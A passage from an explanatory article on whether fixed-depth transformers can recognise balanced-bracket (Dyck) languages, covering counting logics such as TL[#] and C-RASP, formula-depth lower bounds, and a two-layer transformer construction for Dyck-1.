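# Can fixed-depth transformers recognise balanced parentheses? Dyck languages and counting logics

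## Bracket languages, transformers and what recognition means

A Dyck language, named after the German mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of all bracket strings in which every bracket that opens also closes, in the right order, as parentheses do in arithmetic and braces do in computer programs. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, pass their input through the same number of layers however long it is, but brackets can nest more deeply as a string gets longer. The question is whether a transformer with a fixed number of layers, such as two or five, can check bracket strings of every length.

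Published theorems give different answers because they concern different idealisations of the transformer and different ideas of what it means to handle a language. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists a proof that transformers cannot recognise balanced strings over even one type of bracket, and in the same table a construction that handles any number of types. An answer therefore needs to specify which brackets, which network and what counts as success.

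### The bracket languages

In this field a language is just a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The alphabet of Dyck-1 is a single pair of brackets, and Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, define the language by two conditions:

- The balance condition: the whole string has as many closing as opening brackets.
- The prefix condition: no prefix (no initial stretch of the string) has more closing than opening brackets.

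We can easily check whether a string is in Dyck-1 by keeping a count that starts at zero, rises by one at every opening bracket and falls by one at every closing bracket. The string is in Dyck-1 exactly when the count never drops below zero and finishes at zero.

| String | Running count | Balance condition | Prefix condition | In Dyck-1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | holds | holds | yes |
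| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | holds | holds | yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | holds | fails | no |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | fails | holds | no |

The strings `())(` and `()()` each have two opening and two closing brackets, so a test that only counts the total of each symbol cannot tell them apart. The first string is unbalanced because of the order of its brackets, since the third bracket is a closing one with no earlier opening bracket left to match.

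Dyck-k is the same idea with k types of bracket, where each closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unclosed opening one. With round and square brackets, `([])` is in Dyck-2 but `([)]` is not, because the round bracket closes while the square one, opened later, is still open. Counting does not distinguish the two strings. The running count over all brackets is 1, 2, 1, 0 for both, and separate counts for round and square brackets also satisfy both conditions in `([)]`.

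Shuffle-Dyck-k drops that last requirement. A string belongs to it if, for each bracket type, erasing all the other types leaves a balanced string. So `([)]` is in Shuffle-Dyck-2, because erasing the square brackets leaves `()` and erasing the round ones leaves `[]`. Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, note that a machine with k counters recognises Shuffle-Dyck-k. They also point out that the two languages can permit different closing brackets partway through a string. After `([`, the only closing bracket Dyck-2 permits is `]`, while Shuffle-Dyck-2 permits either `]` or `)`.

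With two or more bracket types, Shuffle-Dyck-k is easier for a counting device than Dyck-k, but it ranks higher in the Chomsky hierarchy, which sorts languages by the grammars they need. Dyck-k is context-free, meaning that a grammar with simple rewriting rules generates it, and Shuffle-Dyck-k is not. The hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to which languages are hard for a transformer.

The last variant, Dyck-(k,D), contains the strings of Dyck-k in which the nesting depth never exceeds D. The nesting depth at a point in a string is the number of brackets open there. In `([{}])` it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives regular expressions for the versions with one bracket type, using *a* for an opening bracket and *b* for a closing bracket. They are (*ab*)\* for D = 1 and (*a*(*ab*)\**b*)\* for D = 2, where the star means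 "repeat any number of times, including none". The string `(())` is in the second language but not in the first.

Limiting the nesting depth to D makes the language regular. At any moment the open brackets form a list of at most D items, each of one of k types, so there are 1 + k + k² + … + k^D possible lists. A machine with one state for each list, plus one for failure, recognises the language. This machine is finite but can be very large. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on Dyck-(20,10), which has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, and for which the machine would have about ten trillion states. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, defend the depth limit on the ground that the levels of recursion in natural language are typically bounded by a small constant.

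### Why brackets became a test case

The textbook way to check Dyck-k uses a stack, a pile on which only the top item is accessible. The algorithm puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top item and compares types. It rejects if the types differ or the stack is already empty, and accepts if the stack is empty at the end of the input. On `([)]`, the top item is a square bracket when the round closing bracket arrives, so the algorithm rejects. For Dyck-1, the stack holds only one kind of item, so a counter that tracks its height is enough.

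A transformer has no stack and does not process the string one symbol at a time, so to recognise Dyck-k it would have to reproduce the effect of a stack in some other way.

Dyck languages are also fundamental to the study of context-free languages. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then replacing each bracket with a fixed string, possibly an empty one. Nesting is therefore the one ingredient of context-free languages that regular languages lack. For example, to get the even-length palindromes over *a* and *b*, we start from Dyck-2, keep only the strings in which all opening brackets precede all closing ones (a regular condition), and replace each round bracket with *a* and each square bracket with *b*. The string `([])` then becomes *abba*.

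A network that can recognise Dyck-k cannot necessarily recognise every context-free language. The theorem builds strings from brackets, while a recogniser gets the finished string and would have to work out which brackets it came from. This probably matters for the set of true Boolean formulas, an example Strobl and colleagues mention. The set is context-free, but complexity theorists widely believe that it lies outside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates solve. Several standard models of the transformer recognise only languages in that class. Dyck languages are worth studying because they isolate nesting, but this also limits what we can learn from them about grammar in general.

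Bracket strings are also useful to experimenters because the nesting depth and the partner of each bracket are known exactly, so a researcher can compare a network's internal state with the truth. In English text, by contrast, people argue about the correct parse. Researchers still use brackets for this sort of comparison. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) includes Dyck recognition among the tasks on which it compares seven theories of what transformers can do.

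### The transformer, reduced to what the proofs need

The proofs mostly concern causal transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and positions to its left. The input is a string w₁w₂…wₙ with a special start symbol w₀ in front of it.

1. An embedding turns each symbol into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed size. Some models add a position encoding, a vector that depends on where the symbol stands. Others do without.
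2. In an attention step, each position i computes a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ from its current vector, each by a linear map. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, up to a constant scaling factor. A mask removes every j greater than i, and a weighting rule turns the remaining scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the visible values:

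   cᵢ = αᵢ₀v₀ + αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ

3. The network adds cᵢ to the vector already at position i. A small feed-forward network, the same one at every position, then transforms the result. It sees only its own position, so attention is the sole channel by which information moves along the string.

Steps 2 and 3 together make one layer. Each further layer repeats them, with its own parameters, on the vectors from the layer below. After the last layer, an output function maps the final position's vector to a single number, and the network accepts the string if that number is positive. Real transformers have further parts, such as several parallel attention heads in each layer and a normalisation step that rescales vectors. Some proofs omit normalisation, while others depend on it.

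Attention returns an average rather than a count. Suppose opening brackets have the value 1, closing brackets −1 and the start symbol 0. After `()(`, equal weights give (0 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4, or 1/4, where the running count is 1. The average has the right sign, but dividing by the length of the prefix has shrunk it. If the start symbol instead has the value 1 and everything else 0, the same averaging yields 1/(i + 1) at position i, which determines the position. Hayakawa and Sato use the mask and the start symbol in a similar way to recover both position and nesting depth without any position encoding. The start symbol also provides a token to process when the input is the empty string, which belongs to every Dyck language.

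The weighting rule in step 2 comes in three main forms.

- Softmax attention, the standard kind, makes αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(sᵢⱼ), so every visible position gets some weight.
- Uniform attention gives every visible position the same weight, which softmax also does when all scores are equal.
- Unique hard attention puts the whole weight on one position with the highest score, and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost.

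A fourth variety, average-hard or saturated attention, splits the weight equally among the tied positions. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) showed that this adds expressive power. In older papers, "hard attention" can mean either version.

Theorists also have to decide how finely the network can represent its numbers, and three regimes matter for brackets.

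- Fixed precision throughout rounds every number to a fixed number of bits, including those inside attention. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models*, analyse this regime.
- Fixed precision outside attention rounds everything except the sums inside attention that grow with the length of the input. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, adopt this definition.
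- Log precision allows a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, enough to tell 1/n from zero.

Papers on this subject use "depth" in three senses, which causes confusion. Nesting depth is the number of brackets open at a point in a string, and it reaches 3 in `((()))`. Network depth is the number of layers in a network. Formula depth is the number of counting operators that sit inside one another in a logical formula. "There are as many closing as opening brackets" compares two plain counts, so it has formula depth 1. "The number of prefixes with too many closing brackets is zero" has formula depth 2, because it counts the positions where one count exceeds another. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that formula depth and number of layers correspond exactly for their class of transformers. Nesting depth is not tied to either in this way, since the two quoted conditions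 together define Dyck-1 for strings of any nesting depth.

### What it takes to recognise a language

A transformer recognises a language if, with one fixed set of parameters and in a single pass, it accepts every string in the language and rejects every other string over the same alphabet, whatever the string's length. Strobl and colleagues explain that a transformer that can write intermediate symbols before deciding, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, is far more powerful, and is equivalent to a Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

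The claim that one network works for every length is much stronger than the claim that for every length there is a network that works. There are only finitely many strings of any given length, so a large enough network could store the list of balanced ones. Less crude constructions can also depend on length. If a network decides whether a running average is zero by checking whether it is smaller than some cut-off, a long enough string will produce a nonzero average below the cut-off, and the builder will have to supply a new network. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang call a construction parameter-uniform when its parameters do not depend on the length. Even a parameter-uniform construction can depend on length through its position encodings, since some of these, such as i/n, use the total length n.

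Strobl and colleagues argue that the theory is relevant even though every real model has a maximum input length, because that maximum keeps growing and some theoretical limits seem to appear at modest lengths. Their example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. There are theoretical reasons to expect transformers to struggle with parity, and in experiments they failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. This failure is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that no suitable parameters exist. Conversely, Altabaa and colleagues stress that proofs of ability usually rest on handcrafted parameters, which training isn't guaranteed to find.

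The requirement to reject "every other string" is also more demanding than it sounds. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 round brackets, only 16,796 are in Dyck-1, so a network that rejects everything scores 98.4 per cent on random strings of that length. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) guard against this by making half of their test strings valid. They also create many of the invalid strings by making a few random edits to valid ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

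Much of the experimental literature does not test recognition. A common substitute is next-symbol prediction. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) defines this as the task of taking a prefix of some valid string and outputting the set of symbols that may legally follow. For Dyck-1, an opening bracket is always legal, a closing bracket is legal if the count is above zero, and the string may end if the count is exactly zero, so the current count determines the answer. The network does not have to check the prefix condition, because every input satisfies it by assumption and strings such as `())(` never appear.

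Prediction and recognition are still related. A string is valid if each symbol was legal when it arrived and the string may end where it does, so a perfect predictor already computes most of what a recogniser needs. For state space models, a recurrent alternative to transformers, Sarrof and colleagues need one additional layer to turn a predictor into a recogniser. That extra layer matters when the question is how many layers a task requires.

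Generation needs a different definition from recognition. Producing only valid strings is not enough, since a network that always writes `()()()` does that without capturing Dyck-1. Nor can the definition require invalid strings to have probability zero, because softmax gives every symbol a positive probability. Strobl and colleagues describe one solution, in which the network generates the set of strings whose every symbol has at least some fixed probability ε given the symbols before it. Any network that generates a language in this sense can be turned into a recogniser. Hayakawa and Sato use a stricter definition, which requires the network's next-symbol probabilities to come arbitrarily close to those of a given random process that produces the language. Their constructions use three layers to generate Dyck-k in this sense and five to recognise it. Neither figure is a proven minimum,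 but a recogniser must also catch strings that went wrong long before their last bracket, which a generator need not do.

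## The counting formula for balanced parentheses

The two conditions that define Dyck-1 both concern counts, and a single short formula in the temporal logic TL[#] can express them. TL[#] formulas define exactly the languages that one class of transformers recognises, so we can determine which languages those transformers recognise by working out which ones TL[#] can define.

### The logic

A temporal logic describes a string from one position at a time, much as "it has rained since Tuesday" describes a week from the standpoint of today. In TL[#], a formula is true or false at each position i of a string, and a term has a whole-number value there. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang and colleagues build formulas and terms from a few pieces:

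- Q_σ is true at position i if the symbol there is σ.
- ¬φ ("not φ") and φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ") have their usual meanings.
- #[φ] is a term. Its value at i is the number of positions from 1 up to and including i at which φ is true.
- The constant 1 is a term, and so is the sum of two terms.
- s < t is true at i if the term s has a smaller value there than the term t.

The other arithmetic comparisons follow from these. For instance, s = t is short for ¬(s < t) ∧ ¬(t < s), and #[φ] = 0 can be written as #[φ] < 1.

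A string belongs to a formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position. Temporal logic formulas are usually evaluated at the first position and refer to later ones, but TL[#] formulas are evaluated at the last position and refer to earlier ones. This matches how a causal transformer accepts or rejects a string at its final position.

For brackets, let *open* stand for the test "the symbol here is an opening bracket" and *close* for the corresponding test for closing brackets. The formula for Dyck-1 then has two parts, joined by "and":

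- Balance condition: #[*open*] = #[*close*]
- Prefix condition: #[ #[*open*] < #[*close*] ] = 0

The first part compares the total numbers of opening and closing brackets. In the second, the outer count runs over every position j in the string, and at each j the inner counts cover only the symbols up to j. The inner comparison is therefore true at exactly the positions j where closing brackets outnumber opening ones among the symbols up to j. The prefix condition holds if there are no such positions.

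We need a convention for the empty string because it has no last position. If we evaluate the formula before the first symbol, every count is zero and both parts hold, so the formula correctly accepts the empty string.

### The same logic as a program

Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced TL[#] in *Counting Like Transformers* under the name K_t[#], after a minimal logic of tense called K_t, with # for counting. They also introduced C-RASP, a small programming language that defines the same formal languages as TL[#]. C-RASP (the C stands for counting) is a restricted version of RASP, which other researchers designed in 2021 for writing transformer computations as readable programs.

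A C-RASP program is a list of operations. Each one gives a name to a truth value or a number at every position i, and later lines can use the names from earlier ones. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position. Yang and Chiang's program for Dyck-1 has seven lines:

| Line | Operation | Meaning at position i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(i) := #[j ≤ i] *open*(j) | opening brackets so far |
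| 2 | C(i) := #[j ≤ i] *close*(j) | closing brackets so far |
| 3 | V(i) := O(i) < C(i) | violation: too many closing brackets |
| 4 | N(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j) | violations so far |
| 5 | M(i) := N(i) = 0 | the prefix condition holds |
| 6 | B(i) := O(i) = C(i) | the balance condition holds |
| 7 | D(i) := M(i) ∧ B(i) | both conditions hold |

On `(())()`, which is in Dyck-1, the program computes these values:

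| | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| V | false | false | false | false | false | false |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| B | false | false | false | true | false | true |
| D | false | false | false | **true** | false | **true** |

D is true at the end, so the program accepts. It is also true after four symbols, because `(())` is a balanced string in its own right. On `())(`, which is not in Dyck-1, the values are:

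| | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V | false | false | true | false |
| N | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | true | true | false | false |
| B | false | true | false | true |
| D | false | **true** | false | false |

The last column shows why line 4 is necessary. At the final position the totals agree again and V is back to false, so the values from lines 1 to 3 no longer show that the string went wrong at its third symbol. N still does, because a count over a growing prefix can never go down. The program has no writable memory, so it uses the count of violations to keep track of earlier errors.

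C-RASP has a few conveniences that the logic lacks, such as a conditional term, "x if P, otherwise y". To prove the two equivalent, Yang and Chiang remove these conveniences by splitting into cases. For example, "(x if P, otherwise y) ≤ z" becomes "either P and x ≤ z, or not P and y ≤ z".

Because C-RASP has an exact definition, software can analyse its programs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. Each prefix count becomes a running counter that increases by one when the current symbol qualifies. The tools can check, for instance, whether two programs accept the same strings. They can't always succeed because, as Jiang and colleagues note, it is undecidable whether a C-RASP program recognises even a trivial language.

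### Formula depth, and why Dyck-1 needs two levels

The depth of a formula is how deeply its counting operators are nested. A symbol test or a constant has depth 0, and putting a formula inside #[…] adds 1. Negation doesn't change the depth. The depth of an "and", a sum or a comparison is the larger of the depths of its two parts.

The balance condition has depth 1 and the prefix condition has depth 2, so the whole formula has depth 2. In the program, the same two levels appear as the chain from line 1 through line 3 to line 4. The other lines do not add depth.

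Could a cleverer formula manage with one level? It could not, and the proof is short.

1. In a formula of depth 1, no count contains another count. What stands inside #[…] is therefore some combination of symbol tests, possibly with comparisons of constants, which are true everywhere or false everywhere. Its truth at a position depends only on the symbol there.
2. With two symbols, such a combination can be true of neither bracket, of opening brackets only, of closing brackets only, or of both. At the last position the count is accordingly zero, the total of opening brackets, the total of closing brackets, or the length of the string. All four depend only on the two totals.
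3. Outside the counts, a formula can still test symbols directly, but only at the position where we evaluate it, which is the last one.
4. So any two strings with the same totals and the same last symbol get the same verdict from every formula of depth 1.

The strings `()()` and `)(()` each have two opening and two closing brackets, and each ends in a closing bracket. Only the first is in Dyck-1, so no formula of depth 1 defines Dyck-1. Putting `()` and then `)(` in front of the same nonempty balanced string gives another such pair, so every formula of depth 1 misclassifies at least one string of each even length from four upwards.

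A formula of depth 1 can still use the last symbol to tell `()()` from `())(`, since only the first ends in a closing bracket. Of the six strings of length four with equal totals, the formula "equal totals, and the last symbol is a closing bracket" accepts `(())`, `()()` and `)(()`. The first two are balanced and the third is not, but by step 4 any formula of depth 1 that rejects the third also rejects the first two.

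The argument is a simple case of Yang and colleagues' lemma on the commutativity of depth 1. Under the lemma, if we fix the beginning and a nonempty ending of a string, rearranging the symbols in between without changing the totals doesn't change whether a depth-1 formula is true. The ending must be nonempty because of the direct test in step 3. In the bracket example, the beginning is empty, the ending is the final `)`, and the middle is `()(` in one string and `)((` in the other. The lemma also holds for formulas with some extra tests that depend on the position and the totals, provided that these tests can't distinguish positions within the middle.

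Before K_t[#], the best known lower bound on what softmax transformers can express was FOC[+;MOD], a counting logic with a similar limitation. It cannot express that one position comes before another, and Yang and Chiang show that it cannot define Dyck-1. For each of its formulas there is some distance M such that swapping two symbols exactly M places apart never changes whether the formula accepts the string. Take M opening brackets followed by M closing ones, and swap the first opening bracket with the first closing bracket. The new string starts with a closing bracket, so it is unbalanced, but the formula still accepts it if it accepted the original.

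### More levels define more languages

Yang and colleagues needed the general lemma to prove that every additional level of counting makes new languages definable. Each of their example languages contains the strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of *a*'s and *b*'s, starting with *a*. The string *aabbba*, for instance, has three blocks. They prove that a formula of depth k + 1 can define the language with exactly k + 1 blocks, but no formula of depth k can.

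For the proof, we plot the number of *a*'s so far on the horizontal axis and the number of *b*'s on the vertical axis. Each string is a path that steps right or up with every symbol, and an innermost comparison such as 2·#[Q_a] ≤ 3·#[Q_b] is true on one side of a straight line. A formula has finitely many such lines, so any large enough rectangle contains a smaller one, still as large as we like, that none of them crosses. We keep only the strings that travel to and from this smaller rectangle by fixed routes. The innermost comparisons never change their truth value inside the rectangle, and the position and the totals determine their truth value along the fixed routes. We can therefore replace these comparisons with simpler tests, which removes one level of counting from the formula.

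Repeating this step eventually leaves a formula of depth 1. By the lemma, the order of symbols inside the last rectangle cannot affect whether this formula accepts a string. But with these routes, a change of order there turns a string of k + 1 blocks into one of k + 3. The formula accepts both or rejects both, so it doesn't define the language.

The language of strings with exactly three blocks therefore needs formula depth 3, one more than Dyck-1, even though a machine with a few states can recognise it and no finite machine can recognise Dyck-1. Formula depth reflects how many facts about order must build on one another, as in "a *b* that comes after an *a* that comes after a *b*". Dyck-1 needs only one such fact about each prefix, however deeply its brackets are nested.

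Predicting the next symbol can take fewer levels than recognising the language. For Dyck-1, the legal next symbols depend only on whether #[*close*] is smaller than #[*open*] or equal to it, so formulas of depth 1 are enough. The difference is larger for the block languages. Recognising exactly k blocks takes depth k, but Yang and colleagues prove that prediction takes depth k − 2 for four or more blocks. So we cannot use experiments that train networks on prediction to determine how many levels recognition needs.

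### What else the logic can define

Two levels of counting are enough for some languages that look harder than Dyck-1. One is the set of strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ, in which some number of *a*'s is followed by the same number of *b*'s and then of *c*'s. It is a standard example of a language that is not context-free. Yang and Chiang define it with three requirements:

- #[Q_a ∧ (#[Q_b ∨ Q_c] = 0)] = #[Q_a], where ∨ means "or": every *a* comes before all the *b*'s and *c*'s.
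- #[Q_b ∧ (#[Q_c] = 0)] = #[Q_b]: every *b* comes before all the *c*'s.
- #[Q_a] = #[Q_b] and #[Q_b] = #[Q_c]: the three totals are equal.

All three hold on *aabbcc*. On *abcabc* the totals are also equal, but only one of the two *a*'s has no *b* or *c* before it, so the count is 1 instead of 2 and the first requirement fails. As with brackets, the formula counts the positions where a condition on the prefix holds and compares that count with the required number.

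The logic can also check whether certain symbols occur in a given order with anything in between. For example, the formula #[Q_b ∧ (#[Q_a] ≥ 1)] ≥ 1 is true when some *b* has an *a* before it. Each further symbol in the pattern adds one level of nested counting.

### Two regular languages that it cannot define

The logic cannot define some regular languages that a machine with two or three states recognises. One is PARITY, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* by showing that, on strings of a single repeated symbol, the truth value of any formula eventually stops changing as the string gets longer.

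The proof is by induction on formula depth. At depth 0 there are only symbol tests and constants, and these give the same answer at every position. For a deeper formula, suppose that everything inside its outermost counts has settled by length n. From then on, each further symbol adds 1 to a given count every time or never does. At length i, any comparison between sums of these counts therefore has the form

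c₁·(i − n) + c₂ ≥ c

for some fixed numbers c₁, c₂ and c. If c₁ is positive, the comparison is true for all large i. If c₁ is negative, it is false for all large i, and if c₁ is zero, it never changes. The formula contains finitely many comparisons, so beyond some length all of them have settled, and the verdict has too.

On the strings 1, 11, 111, 1111 and so on, a formula for PARITY would have to alternate between true and false forever, which no TL[#] formula can do. The same argument shows that no formula defines the set of *a*-strings of even length. TL[#] formulas can compare two counts of any size, but they cannot test whether a count is even.

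Adding a test for whether the current position is even makes the second language definable, but PARITY is still not definable. Huang and colleagues prove this by placing each symbol that matters in the middle of a padding block of fixed length. With a suitable length, tests of position and of nearby symbols give the same results in every block, so the problem becomes the one we just saw is impossible.

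The other language is the set of strings over *a* and *b* that contain *aa*. The formula #[Q_a] ≥ 2 does not define it, because it also accepts *aba*. C-RASP has no way to refer to the position immediately before the current one. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026) describe this limit using two standard temporal operators in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*. C-RASP can express "previously φ", which is the same as #[φ] ≥ 1, but not "yesterday φ", which means that φ was true exactly one position ago. A logic with both operators can express "contains *aa*" as "previously (*a* and yesterday *a*)".

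A language may still be definable without the missing operator. Huang and colleagues point out that "contains *ab*" is definable over the alphabet of *a* and *b*, because if an *a* comes anywhere before a *b*, then somewhere between them an *a* must stand directly before a *b*. "Contains *aa*" is not definable, though in 2024 Yang and Chiang could say only that it seemed to be undefinable. Andreas Krebs had proved in 2008 that it is undefinable in a more powerful logic based on majority votes over positions, and Huang and colleagues settled the question by showing that every C-RASP program translates into that logic.

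With brackets in place of letters, this means that no TL[#] formula can tell whether an arbitrary string contains `((`, although a depth-2 formula can check nesting of any depth. Huang and colleagues also show that adding a "previous position" test solves this particular problem, because a program can then count each *a* that directly follows another.

That test does not help with a related language, the strings over *a*, *b* and *e* in which the last symbol other than *e* is a *b*. To recognise it, a program has to skip back over any number of *e*'s to the last *a* or *b*, and Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP cannot do this even with tests for nearby positions and for remainders. When there are several types of bracket, checking a closing bracket also requires finding the most recent relevant symbol. Yang and Chiang had already suspected that the logic could not express Dyck-2.

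## Turning the formula into a two-layer transformer and back

One transformer layer can evaluate one level of counting. The formula for Dyck-1 has two levels, so a two-layer transformer can check it on strings of any length. Conversely, networks of a certain class can be translated into formulas with one level of counting per layer. No formula with a single level defines Dyck-1, so no single-layer network in this class recognises it.

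### The recogniser, step by step

In an appendix to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang and colleagues give a general method for compiling TL[#] formulas into transformers. For Dyck-1, the method produces a transformer with a causal mask, a start symbol and no position encoding.

1. The embedding gives an opening bracket the value 1, a closing bracket −1 and the start symbol 0. A second coordinate holds the same values with the signs reversed.
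2. In layer one, all attention scores are zero, so softmax spreads its weight evenly. Position i sees i + 1 symbols, including the start symbol, so attention returns Bᵢ/(i + 1), where Bᵢ is the running count of opening minus closing brackets. The second coordinate receives −Bᵢ/(i + 1).
3. The network rounds both averages down to a multiple of some fixed step.
4. The feed-forward network of layer one checks the signs. If the first average is negative, there are too many closing brackets, and it writes a violation mark of 1. If neither average is negative, the count is exactly zero, and it writes a balance mark of 1. Otherwise the marks are 0.
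5. Layer two again attends uniformly, this time to the violation marks with a minus sign. If there have been Nᵢ violations so far, the result is −Nᵢ/(i + 1), which the network again rounds down.
6. The feed-forward network of layer two produces a 1 if this last average is not negative and the balance mark is 1. The output function turns 1 into +1 (accept) and 0 into −1 (reject).

In terms of the seven-line C-RASP program, layer one carries out lines 1, 2, 3 and 6, and layer two carries out the rest.

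The string `())()(` has three brackets of each kind but is not in Dyck-1. If all numbers are multiples of 1/2, the network computes these values:

| | start | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Running count Bᵢ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bᵢ/(i + 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/6 | 0 |
| The same, rounded down | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
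| −Bᵢ/(i + 1), rounded down | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violation mark | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Balance mark | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −Nᵢ/(i + 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/5 | −1/3 | −2/7 |
| The same, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Output | +1 | −1 | **+1** | −1 | −1 | −1 | **−1** |

The balance mark is 1 at the last position, so layer two alone causes the rejection. The network would have accepted after the first two symbols, `()`, which are balanced, and it accepts the empty string at the start symbol.

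The same method handles any comparison between counts. Attention averages the relevant truth values, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the start symbol supplies the constant. For #[Q_a] ≥ 2, for example, the embedding gives every *a* the value 1 and the start symbol −2, so the average is (#[Q_a] − 2)/(i + 1). The inequality holds exactly when this average is nonnegative. Subformulas of the same depth are computed in parallel in separate coordinates, so a longer formula of the same depth needs wider vectors but not more layers.

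### A gap of 1/n

Step 4 is the difficult part of the construction. A string of 499 opening brackets, then 500 closing ones, then one more opening bracket has 1,000 symbols and a single violation, at position 999, where the average is −1/1,000. The feed-forward network must turn this average into a full violation mark of 1 while leaving 0 at 0.

A feed-forward network with the usual ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, computes a continuous function made of straight pieces, so it cannot jump from one value to another. To rise from 0 to 1 across a gap of 1/1,000, it needs a slope of 1,000, and for a string a thousand times as long, it needs a slope of about a million. Any network with fixed parameters has a maximum slope, so beyond some length the gap is too small for it to rise from 0 to 1.

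Yang and colleagues solve this with their definition of rounding. Their numbers have a fixed number s of bits after the binary point, so they are multiples of 2⁻ˢ, and to round a number is to take the greatest multiple that does not exceed it. A negative average, however close to zero, therefore becomes −2⁻ˢ or less. An average of zero or more stays at zero or more. With a step of 1/2, both −1/6 and −1/1,000 become −1/2. After rounding, the gap is the same at every length, and a small network can cross it. For a step of 1/2, the violation mark for a rounded average x is

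ReLU(−2x) − ReLU(−2x − 1)

which is 0 when x is zero or positive and 1 when x is −1/2 or lower.

The direction of rounding matters. If the network rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/2 instead, the −1/6 at position 5 of the worked example would become 0 and its violation mark would disappear. With a finer step, the same thing would happen at a later position in a longer string. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to the nearest value by default, so the rule is a convenient idealisation. The construction also requires that the sums inside attention not be rounded.

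### Recovering the sign with layer normalisation

Yang and Chiang had compiled the same logic in 2024 without rounding, for transformers that compute with exact real numbers. They enlarged the gap with layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries and then divides by the standard deviation. This division magnifies a vector whose entries are all tiny. But layer normalisation rescales the whole vector at once, so a tiny entry in a vector that also contains a 1 stays tiny in comparison.

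The construction therefore makes all the numbers in the vector equally tiny first. It stores every quantity twice, with opposite signs, so that the mean is always zero. Each attention layer also averages a marker that is 1 at the start symbol and 0 elsewhere, which yields 1/(i + 1). To test whether C₁ ≤ C₂ for two counts, the feed-forward network takes

(C₂ − C₁ + ½)/(i + 1)

and clips it to the range from −½/(i + 1) to ½/(i + 1). Counts are whole numbers, so C₂ − C₁ + ½ is never strictly between −½ and ½, and the clipped value always lies at one end of the range. The network clips every other coordinate to the same range. All coordinates now have the same absolute value, and layer normalisation scales each of them to exactly 1 or −1.

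At position 999 of the long string, for instance, the test "closing ≤ opening" gives (499 − 500 + ½)/1,000, or −0.0005. Every other coordinate is also 0.0005 or −0.0005, and after normalisation the test's value is −1, meaning false. The same parameters work for a string of length one million.

Clipping turns both the counts and the truth values into 1 or −1. This destroys the counts but preserves the signs of the truth values. Losing the counts is harmless because each layer finishes its comparisons before clipping, and later layers use only the truth values.

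The construction requires layer normalisation without the small constant that implementations normally add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.00001, a vector with entries of ±0.0005 would come out at about ±0.16 instead of ±1, and longer strings would shrink it further. *The Transformer Cookbook* explains that layer normalisation has a maximum slope, like the rest of the network, only if the constant is positive. Yang and Chiang also place the normalisation after each sublayer, as the original 2017 transformer did, whereas most current models place it before.

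### A simpler construction, and a formal check of it

The Cookbook has its own two-layer construction for Dyck-1, based on work by Bhattamishra and colleagues from 2020. It uses neither layer normalisation nor a start symbol, and it keeps four numbers at each position:

- oᵢ, which is 1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one
- Bᵢ/i, the average of o₁ to oᵢ, from the attention step of layer one
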